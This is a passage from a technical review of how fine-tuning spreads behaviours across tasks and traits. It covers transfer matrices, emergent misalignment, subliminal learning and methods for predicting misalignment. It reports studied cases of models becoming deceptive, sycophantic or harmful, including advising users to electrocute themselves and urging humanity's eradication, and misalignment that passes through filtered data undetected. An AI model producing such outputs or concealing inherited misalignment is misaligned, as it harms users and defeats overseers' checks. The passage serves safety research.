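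The learned correction is safer because it uses predictions only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a new model answers 60 percent of the sampled questions correctly, and a regression on earlier models' answers predicts 55 percent for those questions and 50 percent for the rest. The sample was apparently 5 points too easy, so the estimate for a large benchmark drops to about 55 percent. If the regression is 20 points too low everywhere, the difference between its two predictions is still 5 points, and the estimate doesn't change. A low-rank model could supply the predictions instead, and the correction would then help if the matrix is informative and do little harm if it isn't.

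Zhang and colleagues estimate a benchmark's score from its own questions, while BenchPress uses scores on other benchmarks, so their error rates don't apply directly to BenchPress. The test on 27 new models shows that BenchPress still works on models released later. It is weaker evidence that BenchPress works on better models, because the new releases include small, cheap models such as GPT-4.1 nano, and many of the others had recent rivals of similar strength in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend using scaling trends instead to predict the scores of a model stronger than any in the table.

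The plain average of 50 random questions had an average error of 4.6 to 4.8 points, about the same as BenchPress's median error when it uses no questions from the benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different benchmarks, but it suggests that when questions are quick to run, testing a small sample is about as accurate as completion and doesn't depend on the new model resembling old ones. Completion is more useful for agent benchmarks, where 50 tasks may be the entire test and each one can take hours.

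### What carries over to transfer matrices

Subtracting the starting model's row of scores from the fine-tuned model's row gives one row of a transfer matrix. If two factors exactly determined the scores of all such models, the same factors would determine their transfer effects, at least when the effects are measured on the same scale as the scores.

Benchmark scores follow the factors only approximately. In the part of the matrix from Krishna and colleagues shown earlier, half of the 20 effects between different datasets were smaller than 4.6 points, BenchPress's median error. A two-factor model could therefore predict every score reasonably well and still miss most of the transfer. Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset may also change a model in ways that finished models rarely differ, because developers train those models on many things at once. The rank of 2, the names of the factors and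 the correlations between benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about transfer.

The lessons about testing still apply to transfer matrices. To test predictions for an unusually strong source, such as a dataset larger or more harmful than any before it, the model should be fitted to the weaker sources and tested on the strongest. There is also a risk like the one the harness factor showed. If a transfer matrix is built from several versions of the same few datasets, its main factors may describe how those versions differ and may not help predict transfer from a new kind of source.

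Averages can also make a matrix look simpler than it is. When Shi and colleagues replaced the 54 benchmark averages with results on 5,896 separate tasks, the share of variance explained by the first factor fell from 67 to 32 percent. Some of this drop is due to noise, which averaging removes, but averaging also removes real differences between tasks. Likewise, the average rate of harmful answers over hundreds of prompts might be easy to predict even if the few prompts that trigger them are not.

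The biggest practical difference between a benchmark-score matrix and a transfer matrix is how much work it takes to add a row. Developers publish benchmark scores anyway, so adding a row of them takes almost no work. BenchPress had 84 rows, and by August 2026 the collection had grown to 129 models and 253 benchmarks under the same rules. Every new row of a transfer matrix needs a training run, so methods often have far fewer rows to learn from. Having fewer rows would also limit the reliability network, which needs many hidden entries from many different rows to learn which predictions go wrong.

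## How trained behaviors spread across tasks, domains and traits

Transfer matrices for behavior have the same form as those for skills, but their columns measure traits such as harmful advice, deception or a fondness for owls. Two discoveries prompted most of this work. One, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), came when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and argued for eradicating humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, in many models, for example by fine-tuning them on bad medical or financial advice.

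The second discovery was subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues generated number sequences with a teacher model that preferred owls, and a student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. According to Askin and colleagues' summary, misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, code and worked reasoning, even though the researchers had filtered out anything related to it.

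These experiments filled in only a few rows of the matrix. They showed that training on one source can affect many targets, but predicting which targets another source will affect requires many rows.

### Misalignment across tasks and domains

Askin and colleagues crossed three domains with four tasks, which makes their grid well suited to separating general levels of transfer from effects specific to particular pairings. For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a copy of each of three open models on 4,100 harmful answers, then tested each copy on 400 prompts from every combination. With 400 prompts, the standard error of an entry is at most 2.5 percentage points, but each row comes from a single training run.

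The rows differ mostly by task. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers over all 12 kinds of test prompt, averaged over the three training domains:

| Model | Trained on advice | Summarization | Tutoring | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 56.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 52.3 | 24.2 | 62.7 | 46.7 |

For OLMo, the same averages by training domain are 46.1 for medicine, 45.5 for sports and 47.9 for finance. Changing the training task therefore shifts a row's average by up to 38.5 points, while changing the domain shifts it by at most 2.4. The additive baseline can represent both because they are row effects.

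Tasks may differ because the model had learned some better than others beforehand. Askin and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where every task has two acceptable answers and they call one of them "aligned". They trained a small model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other answer in one domain. Across six tasks, the switch spread further to other domains when the model had learned the task well. This relation weakened but remained after they divided the spread by the effect in the training domain.

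Transfer also depended on the model's pretraining data. When the share of misaligned answers in that data rose from 32.5 to 100 percent, the rate of misaligned answers in other cells rose from about 7 to 15 percent for the hardest task but stayed between 15 and 18 percent for the easiest. A row measured on one model may therefore not predict the same row well on a model with different pretraining, at least for hard tasks.

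Columns also have general levels, because some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer than others. It is easy to give bad advice in response to a question about a risky investment, while a harmful summary of a math passage would probably be incoherent. Askin and colleagues call this room a prompt's "EM surface". They had a language model label 240 prompts as low, medium or high from the text alone. After fine-tuning, models generally gave more misaligned answers to prompts with higher labels. Such labels are side information about columns, so they could help with predictions for a target that nobody has tested.

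Activations are another kind of side information. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations recorded before fine-tuning how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the distance between the original model's activations on the training prompts and on a test prompt. Unlike a column label, that distance depends on both the source and the target, so it could also help predict interactions between them.

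### What the levels leave unexplained

The interactions are easiest to see in a block of 16 cells from a related experiment by Askin and colleagues. They first misaligned a teacher on one combination of domain and task. A student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on general prompts, with answers filtered to remove misaligned ones. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from the students, which all started from Qwen3-14B:

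| Teacher misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |
| Medical advice | 44.2 | 4.5 | 87.5 | 28.0 |
| Financial tutoring | 53.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 61.3 |

Row levels account for 39 percent of the variance in this block, column levels for 30 percent and interactions for the other 31 percent. More than half of the interaction comes from the diagonal, where each source affects its own target by 11 to 27 points more than the row and column levels alone would predict.

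Askin and colleagues conclude from the full matrices that misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts from the same domain. The block above is not a fair test of this, because its only same-domain pair is medical tutoring and medical advice. They found that misalignment spreads strongly between tutoring and advice in general, perhaps because both tell the user what to do.

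In their Llama experiments, a student whose teacher was misaligned on medical advice gave misaligned answers to 63.5 percent of prompts for financial advice but only 18.0 percent of prompts for medical summaries. Much of that gap is a column effect, since even a student whose teacher was misaligned on medical summaries gave misaligned medical summaries only 30.8 percent of the time.

The artificial data allow better control. After fine-tuning on one task in one domain, the rate of misaligned answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 points in all five domains, including one that shared almost nothing with the training domain. On the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about 0 to 78 points and was largest where the task used a similar rule, such as picking an item by how often it appears. This supports the conclusion about tasks, but it is only one row of a matrix, so some of the differences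 between the other tasks could be column effects that would appear with any source task.

Undoing misalignment produces a much simpler matrix. Askin and colleagues trained each misaligned model on good answers from one of the 12 combinations, then measured its average misalignment on broad prompts. Most results were near zero, whichever combination they used. If each entry records the change in misalignment, the entries in a model's row are all roughly minus its starting rate, so a single value per row is enough to predict them. Good behavior spread almost uniformly in this experiment, which is little help in predicting where bad behavior will spread.

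### Separating the teacher from the data

In ordinary subliminal learning, the same teacher writes the training data and serves as the model the student imitates, so it isn't clear which role a row describes. Askin and colleagues separated the roles by having one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities that the student learned to match.

The teacher affected the student's four rates far more than the model that wrote the answers did. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, the rates were 65.2, 25.8, 74.8 and 45.2 when the teacher also wrote the answers, and 61.5, 26.5, 76.0 and 42.8 when a model misaligned on sports summaries wrote them. When the sports-summary model was the teacher and the medical-tutoring model wrote the answers, the rates fell to 5.0, 19.5, 20.8 and 5.8.

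The choice of prompts mainly affected how much misalignment transferred to the students. Llama students that learned from misaligned teachers on general prompts gave misaligned answers 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for those that learned on math problems, even though the math set had about six times as many examples. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time.

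If the teacher determines the pattern and the data determine its strength, a known teacher with new data should produce a row roughly proportional to an old one, which a low-rank model can use. In one Llama example, replacing the model that wrote the answers lowered the four rates to between 82 and 94 percent of their earlier values. Measuring only the first new rate and scaling the old row to match would have predicted the other three to within 5 points. A new teacher would still need its own row.

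Misalignment also spread when the student wrote all the answers and the teacher only scored their tokens. Averaged over all 12 sources and 12 targets, these Llama students gave misaligned answers 41.2 percent of the time, versus 52.1 percent for their teachers. Removing the student's misaligned answers before each update made no real difference. The training text may therefore be harmless whatever the teacher is like, so inspecting it can't reveal which row of the matrix applies.

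### Thirty traits at a time

The largest behavior matrices cover harmless preferences. Zhao and Zhong built 30 matrices, each 30 by 30, for cities, animals and colors, using five open models and several kinds of training data, including numbers, chemical symbols and Python code. Each matrix measures how a teacher's favorite changes the log-probability of every possible favorite in the student.

Related traits formed clusters. Zhao and Zhong grouped the traits by geography, type of animal or hue, removed the row and column levels, and excluded each trait's effect on itself. Transfer was stronger within groups than between them in all 30 matrices. The difference ranged from 0.03 to 5.84 natural-log units, or a factor of about 1.03 to 340 in probability.

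In 678 of 900 cases (75.3 percent), the student gained more in some other trait than in the teacher's own. In 508 of those cases, at least one of the traits that gained more was in the same group as the teacher's. For example, a teacher whose trait was a love of vermilion made its student about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" and 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet". The student was only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion", so a test for that trait alone would have found almost no effect.

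A larger gain in log-probability doesn't always mean a more likely answer. When the choice was limited to the 30 colors, the vermilion student gave scarlet 83 percent of the probability, red 17 percent and vermilion 0.0014 percent. Zhao and Zhong converted three matrices from average log gains to average final probabilities, and the interactions on the two scales correlated at only 0.26 to 0.46. A model could therefore complete the log-probability matrix accurately and still be wrong about which trait users will see.

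The effective rank of one matrix of colors rose from 1.09 after 43 training steps to 4.74 after 471. The early value reflects a column effect. Before training, blue had 88.5 percent of the probability among the 30 colors. After 43 steps, its probability had fallen with 29 of the 30 teachers, while that of most other colors had risen. The rows were nearly identical at that point, so the additive baseline could have predicted most of the matrix.

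The final value is still low for a matrix of this size. By the same formula, a table of random numbers would have an effective rank of about 18, and a table where each color affected only itself, all by the same amount, would have an effective rank of 30. But Zhao and Zhong didn't subtract row or column levels, so some of the concentration comes from effects that the additive baseline can represent.

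Comparisons between models suggest that the clusters are more stable than the individual cells. Zhao and Zhong averaged each matrix into 36 effects of one group on another, then compared models. They did the same for the 870 separate effects between different traits. The table gives the median correlation between two models after removing row and column levels:

| Traits | Averages between groups | Individual effects |
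|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Animals | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Colors | 0.59 | 0.30 |

At a correlation of 0.32, one model's interactions explain only about 10 percent of the variation in another's. Each matrix comes from one training run per teacher, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement is noise. Either way, a model built on a few clusters might predict that a love of emerald will spread to other greens, but not which ones.

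Traits also combine in ways that their separate rows don't predict. A teacher that loved red raised its student's log-probability of "red" by 8.8 compared with a control. The gain was 10.2 when the teacher loved red and scarlet, and 5.1 when it loved red and cerulean. When the teacher loved red, cerulean and azure, the log-probability of "red" was 1.3 below the control. Zhao and Zhong picked these examples by hand, but they saw a similar effect in 100 randomly sampled pairs of colors. One color finished above the control and the other below it in 58 percent of pairs with opposed activation patterns, but in only 22 percent of pairs with similar patterns.

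### Harm that stays near the diagonal

Some harmful training effects hardly spread. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that are fine in their own context but harmful in another. In the first training set, the answers recommend choosing animals by sex, which is normal in breeding, and the test questions are about fairness between men and women. In the second, the answers recommend keeping and sharing research data, and the test questions are about users' private data. In the third, the answers describe dangerous acts factually, such as animals jumping off cliffs, and the test questions are about people's safety.

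The table gives the change in the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over four open models:

| Training set | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal breeding | 37.4 | 4.5 | −4.2 |
| Research data | 1.1 | 20.2 | −4.5 |
| Dangerous acts | −0.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 |

The largest off-diagonal effect was on privacy in the smaller Llama model, where training on dangerous acts raised the misalignment rate from 2.4 to 13.0 percent. Even there, training on research data raised it more, to 31.2 percent.

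Completion fails on a nearly diagonal matrix for the reasons given earlier. If the 37.4 in the top left corner were missing, the additive baseline would predict −6.8, and a matrix of rank 2 would require 0.4. Both values would suggest that training on animal breeding is safe for gender equality, but that pairing is the most harmful in the table.

General safety tests wouldn't have revealed the harm either, since none of the fine-tuned models gave more than 2 percent misaligned answers on the usual questions for emergent misalignment. Bakman and colleagues found it because they had written each test to match a training set. Someone who hadn't thought of the connection wouldn't have written the test, so their transfer matrix would have no column for it.

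Repair was less general here than in the experiments by Askin and colleagues. Adding good answers from the affected domain reliably reduced the harm to privacy, but mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the training set, did not. The two studies differ in the kind of harm and in method, since Askin and colleagues trained on good answers after the harmful training was over.

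Whether a behavior spreads can also depend on what the model learned before. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), an initial round of training linked two behaviors without making the model show either much. Later fine-tuning on one of them raised both. Without the first round, the same fine-tuning raised only the behavior it targeted. Two models that look alike in tests can therefore have different transfer matrices, one nearly diagonal and the other not. These links were artificial, and it isn't known how often ordinary training creates similar ones.

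### Testing whether one factor is enough

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single misalignment rate, which assumes that models become misaligned to different degrees but in much the same way. Domingues and colleagues tested this assumption with a benchmark of eight behaviors: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination, sycophancy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, giving 104 rows, one for each combination of model and dataset.

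Each entry is the rise in a behavior's rate divided by the most it could have risen, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always shows the behavior. The entries exclude test prompts from the training domain. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers for each of the 13 datasets, using the same prompts as for the bad answers in 12 of them. The average entry was 0.23 after training on the bad answers and −0.02 after training on the good ones, so the content of the answers seems to cause the effect.

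The eight behaviors mostly rose together. One factor explained 77.5 percent of the variance, a second explained 9.8 percent and mainly reflected deception, and a third explained 4.1 percent and mainly reflected help with weapons. Domingues and colleagues summarize the concentration as

effective dimensionality = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of variance)

which comes to 1.63. Shuffling the behavior labels within the table raises it to 7.38, close to the maximum of 8.

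This result doesn't show that a low-rank model can predict the effects of a new dataset. Before computing the factors, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile, which removed the differences between datasets that a transfer matrix is meant to predict. The remaining differences were between models trained on the same dataset, and some models are far easier to misalign than others. Averaged over datasets and behaviors, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The first factor therefore largely describes how susceptible a model is to misalignment, much as the first factor in a table of benchmark scores describes general capability.

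Other results from the benchmark include those differences and look less simple. The usual test of eight broad questions predicted the overall size of the shift well (rank correlation 0.84) but left 40.5 percent of the variance in the profiles unexplained. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code and training on bad math answers both gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, but the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the bad math answers raised deception by 0.31.

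Gemma-4-31B shows how a single-factor model can fail to predict one behavior. Averaged over the datasets, seven of its behaviors rose by less than 0.07, while deception rose by 0.425. If the deception figure were missing, scaling the other models' average profile to fit Gemma's seven known behaviors would predict 0.05. The additive baseline would predict 0.24, which is closer but still far too low. The measurement scale somewhat exaggerates how much deception stands out, because Gemma already gave deceptive answers in 70 percent of these tests before training and had little room left. In percentage points, its deception rate rose by 12 and none of the others rose by more than 7.

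### Predicting hidden cells

No published study seems to have hidden entries of a behavior matrix and predicted them with a low-rank model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) comes closest. It measures how training a model to show one trait changes its other traits, which it calls "spillover", and compares several ways of predicting spillover. The best predictions came from assuming that a model will change in the same way as other models trained with the same method and data.

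This amounts to copying a row from one model's matrix to another's, so it works only if someone has already trained another model on the same source dataset. The trait matrices of Zhao and Zhong agree only weakly between models, which suggests that a copied row may predict general levels more reliably than particular pairs.

In the same study, the changes caused by training one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with no particular target had a correlation of 0.58 with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. A low-rank model would have to predict spillover better than this baseline to provide evidence of special links between traits. The effect of trait B on trait A predicted the effect of A on B poorly under supervised fine-tuning (0.18), but better under reinforcement learning (0.56).

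The 4-by-4 block from Askin and colleagues is complete enough for a very small completion test. Hiding each of the 16 cells in turn and predicting it from the other 15 gives these typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points:

| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average of the other cells | 25 |
| Additive baseline | 23 |
| One latent factor | 24 |

All three do about equally badly, even though one factor explains 94 percent of the sum of squares when no cells are hidden. Four sources are too few to tell whether a low-rank model would do better on a larger matrix. The worst errors again include a cell on the diagonal, where the teacher was misaligned on medical advice and the student was tested on the same. The additive baseline predicts a misalignment rate of about 40 percent for that cell and the single factor about 38, but the measured rate was 87.5 percent.

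## Predicting where a behavior will appear after a new training run

A few tests of a newly trained model can help predict how it will behave elsewhere, but a prediction made before the training run can use only the dataset, the starting model and the results of earlier runs.

### A straight line between domains

To study prediction after training, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine. Learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some runs barely changed the model while others thoroughly trained it to show the trait.

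For each pair of domains, the rates of unsafe answers inside and outside the training domain lay close to a straight line in probit units, of the form introduced earlier. The table illustrates this with two invented lines for models trained on medical advice. The line for home repair has an intercept α of −0.5 and a slope β of 0.7, and the line for cooking has an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.4. Each cell gives the probit, with the rate of unsafe answers in brackets.

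| Run | Medicine | Home repair | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.28 (10%) | −1.40 (8%) | −1.51 (7%) |
| Medium | 0 (50%) | −0.50 (31%) | −1.00 (16%) |
| Strong | 1.28 (90%) | 0.40 (65%) | −0.49 (31%) |

If every point lies on its line, this kind of table has low rank. Let xᵢ be the probit of run i's rate in the training domain. The entry for run i and test domain j is then

αⱼ + βⱼxᵢ = 1 × αⱼ + xᵢ × βⱼ

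Each product on the right is a row score times a column score, so the matrix is the sum of two latent factors and has rank at most 2, regardless of the number of runs and test domains. The training domain fits the same formula, with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

A rank-2 matrix normally needs two seed entries per new row, but one is enough here because every run scores 1 on the first factor. Measuring the rate in the training domain gives the other score, and the fitted lines give the rest of the row. The additive baseline can predict the rest of the row accurately only if all the slopes are equal. The slopes differ in the invented table, where going from the weak run to the strong one raises the probit by 1.8 for home repair but only 1.0 for cooking.

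The rows of this matrix are repeated runs on one training domain, so the result doesn't show that a matrix with rows from different training domains has low rank. Each new training domain has its own intercepts and slopes, so it can add two to the rank. The experiments on unsafe advice used two training domains and six test domains, so the lines allow the combined table a rank of up to 4. A third training domain would raise that limit to 6, which is already the maximum rank for a table with six columns.

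### How well the line predicts a new model

Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the runs of all five models and fitted one line to each pair of domains. R², the share of variance the line explains, was at least 0.9 in the 14 pairs of their main comparison. Some of this close fit comes from the wide range of learning rates, since almost any two measures of the trait will both be higher in a run where the model learns it fully than in one where it learns nothing.

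They also fitted the lines to four models and used them to predict the fifth model's rates outside the training domain. An R² of 0 here means the line did no better than always guessing the fifth model's average rate, and worse predictions give a negative R².

| Trait | Tests | Median R² | Tests with negative R² | Median error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 50 | 0.67 | 7 | 10.1 |
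| Sycophancy | 40 | 0.94 | 0 | 9.9 |

The two traits have almost the same error in percentage points despite the large difference in R², probably because sycophancy varied more outside the training domain. The worst R² was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B trained on extreme sports and tested on cooking, but the typical error was only 14.3 points, because the model's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly changed between runs.

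For sycophancy, simply predicting the same rate in every domain might work just as well. Mukherjee and colleagues note that the model behaved in other domains almost as if it had trained on them. They don't report how accurate that prediction would be, or how accurate an additive baseline in probit units would be.

### When the line has to be refitted

A line fitted to one pair of domains doesn't apply to another pair, or even to the same pair in the other direction. For OLMo-3-7B, the slope was 0.82 from medicine to extreme sports and 0.16 in the other direction. Adding a test domain takes fairly little work, because researchers can test the models they have already trained. Adding a training domain requires several new runs of different strengths to fit a line.

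The slope also depends on which layers of the model change during training. It varied by at most 0.13 when Mukherjee and colleagues changed the weight decay of one model or replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA. Training only three consecutive layers made a bigger difference. For transfer from medicine to home repair, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The slope was lower for the last three layers than for the first three in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice domains.

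To check that fitting lines had not produced this result, they compared runs whose rates in the training domain differed by at most two points. Where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the run that changed the last layers gave fewer unsafe answers in other domains in 94.4 percent of comparisons. The median difference was 28 points. A completion model fitted to ordinary runs would therefore overestimate how far the trait spreads from a run that changed the last layers, unless the model included the trained layers as side information. The runs showed no such pattern for sycophancy.

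The seed entry also has to be graded by the same judge, with the same instructions, as the earlier data. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied two sets of instructions to the same 547,156 answers, 25.4 percent were graded unsafe under one set and 4.3 percent under the other. The lines had similar slopes under both sets, but a rate measured with one would give a wrong prediction on a line fitted with the other.

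### Distance in the starting model's activations

For a dataset that nobody has trained on, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests a predictor based on the starting model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing text. The method runs the model on all the training prompts, averages their activations at a middle layer, and compares each test prompt with that average:

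distance = 1 − cosine(test prompt, average training prompt)

The researchers collected 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They fine-tuned models on harmful datasets, using 12 combinations of model and dataset, and had another model score the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for harm. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

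This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. The researchers sorted the questions by distance into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. If distance explained 5 percent of the variation between questions (a correlation of −0.22) and the rest were independent noise, averaging over 20 questions would strengthen the correlation to about −0.72. They also report the result from the layer with the strongest correlation, and nobody would know which layer that was before training, although the relationship held across many layers.

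Part of the result may be a column effect, because open-ended questions leave more room for harm whatever the model trained on. These questions tended to lie closer to the training data for the medical, financial and sports datasets, but not for the insecure-code dataset. When the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, harm changed a lot, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on the 822 questions did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it requires the training run and hundreds of measurements first.

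The choice of distance measure also matters. With straight-line distance instead of the cosine, the relationship reversed for Gemma trained on insecure code, because straight-line distance mainly reflected the overall size of the activations.

A completion model could use distance as a score for each source-target pair. Each correlation was computed within a single fine-tuned model, so the score helps rank the targets of a new source. These results don't show that it can predict which of two datasets is more harmful overall.

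Zhang and colleagues worked on the related problem of predicting how a model that has already been fine-tuned will score on a new question. They measured how strongly each question's activations in the model before fine-tuning pointed along 150 random directions, then used these measurements to fit a regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. The regression explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit. In a transfer matrix, this method would help fill in new columns for a row that already has many entries.

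### Imitating training by adding activations

Instead of measuring a distance, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. They run the starting model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token of each, layer by layer. While the model answers a test question, they add this average to its activations:

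new activation = old activation + strength × dataset average

The predicted rate of a behavior is how often the altered model shows it. Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that look harmless but can change a model's favorite animal, place or leader. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each dataset's target:

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
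|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions are close for pandas and the UK, but far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge it both gave predictions of zero in every case. The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning on the panda data.

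Having to choose the strength of the addition is a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction, but a new dataset would have no known outcome to show which result is best. For Reagan, the predictions were between 15 and 22 percent at strengths 1 and 2, and at strength 3 the output began to break down. A completion model could help by keeping the strength fixed and learning from earlier runs how the imitated effect relates to the real one.

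Training on ordinary data lowered the model's preference for New York from 75.8 to 0.8 percent, so fine-tuning in general seems to lower that column's values. Even a simple average of the column over earlier runs would have predicted a fall.

The results on safety are weaker. The starting model gave unsafe answers to 40.75 percent of attack prompts, and after training on four different datasets the rates were between 41.9 and 47.9 percent. The predictions were off by an average of 4.0 points, while predicting no change would have been off by 4.2. They also ranked the datasets in nearly the reverse order, and were lowest for the two code datasets, which raised the rate most.

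### Persona vectors

A persona vector represents a trait as a direction in a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the difference between the average activations for two groups of responses, one with the trait and one without. The responses can be generated from a short description of the trait, so computing the vector doesn't require a training run. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025.

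Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, compared persona vectors and other predictors with a large measured matrix. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and trained separate copies of four open models on 49 of them, one value per copy, using two methods. They tested every copy on dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. An entry of 0.5 in the matrix means that training on the source value closed half the remaining gap to always acting on the target value.

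The prediction for each pair was the cosine between the two values' vectors. The best activation-based methods, including persona vectors, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects between different values. Comparing the values' text descriptions gave only 0.05. Examples of how a model acts on a value are therefore much more useful than a short description for predicting how training on it will affect other values.

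A correlation of 0.45 leaves about four fifths of the variation in the ranks unexplained. Liu and colleagues didn't subtract row and column levels or include an additive baseline, so the correlation doesn't show how well the vectors predict interactions. The cosine is also the same in both directions, so it can't capture any asymmetry in transfer.

The similarities between persona vectors were much the same in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This would be useful in a completion model because researchers could compute the vectors once and use them as features for several models.

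However, fine-tuning doesn't always move a model along its persona vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model shifted toward a misaligned persona when fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA, but not when all its weights were trained on the same data. A predictor fitted to LoRA runs might therefore fail on full fine-tuning.

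### Steering with the teacher's instruction

Zhao and Zhong provide the best evidence that activations can predict interactions. They compared six predictors with their matrices of trait transfer in subliminal learning, after subtracting row and column levels from both. None of the predictors requires training a student.

The most accurate method, prompt steering, uses the change in activations caused by the teacher's instruction. Suppose the instruction is to love emerald. Zhao and Zhong record how it changes the model's activations just before the model writes a list of numbers, and average the change over 1,024 prompts. They then remove the instruction and ask the model about its favorite color, adding 0.3 times the average change to every layer while it answers. The predicted effect on each color is the resulting change in that color's log-probability.

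Three of the other predictors use "linked" numbers. A number is linked to a trait if telling the model that it loves the number makes the model more likely to name the trait. The table gives correlations for Qwen2.5-7B over 12 settings, which combine four families of traits with three kinds of training. Two of the kinds of training use numbers, and the third uses arbitrary tokens instead.

| Predictor | Lowest | Average | Highest |
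|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Angle between the instruction's activation change and a vector trained to produce the answer | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Similarity of two traits' effects on the probability of each number | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Teacher's shift toward numbers linked to the answer | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Information that the answer's linked numbers carry about the teacher's trait | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
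| Angle between vectors trained to produce the answer and the teacher trait's most linked number | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The predictors based on a few linked numbers did poorly, so a trait's influence seems spread over many small changes in the output. In the usual form of subliminal learning, where the student trains on lists of numbers, prompt steering had a correlation of 0.80 for colors, 0.48 for animals, 0.46 for cities and 0.35 for trees. The other settings trained the student directly on the teacher's probabilities, which made transfer easier to predict with numbers.

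All these correlations include each trait's effect on itself. Without those cells, the correlation for colors was 0.74 at the end of training. Early in the same run it was 0.15, so the method may not work for short runs, in which most of the transfer is still a shared column effect.

Prompt steering resembles the method of Wang and colleagues, but it adds the difference an instruction makes to the activations, rather than a dataset's average activation. Taking a difference removes whatever all lists of numbers have in common, which may be one reason it works better. But it requires knowing the teacher's instruction, so someone who has only the numbers and doesn't know that the teacher loved emerald can't compute the prediction.

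A completion model could predict the interactions for a new teacher before any student trains. Its predictions would still need scaling, because they could correlate highly with the actual effects but be too large or too small.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of steering for 67 behaviors in three models. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the target behavior, and the model's activations before steering helped predict its sign. If training works the same way, column averages could predict the size of an effect, and activations could predict its sign.

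### Reading the dataset

A language model can also read the training data and forecast how training will change behavior. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. The forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one misbehavior, and by more than harmless training does.

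Leading language models did poorly when they simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability. Chen and colleagues did better by combining four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often the misbehavior increased in earlier runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward that misbehavior, as rated by a language model
- the dataset's highest such rating for any misbehavior
- how often the starting model already misbehaves in this way

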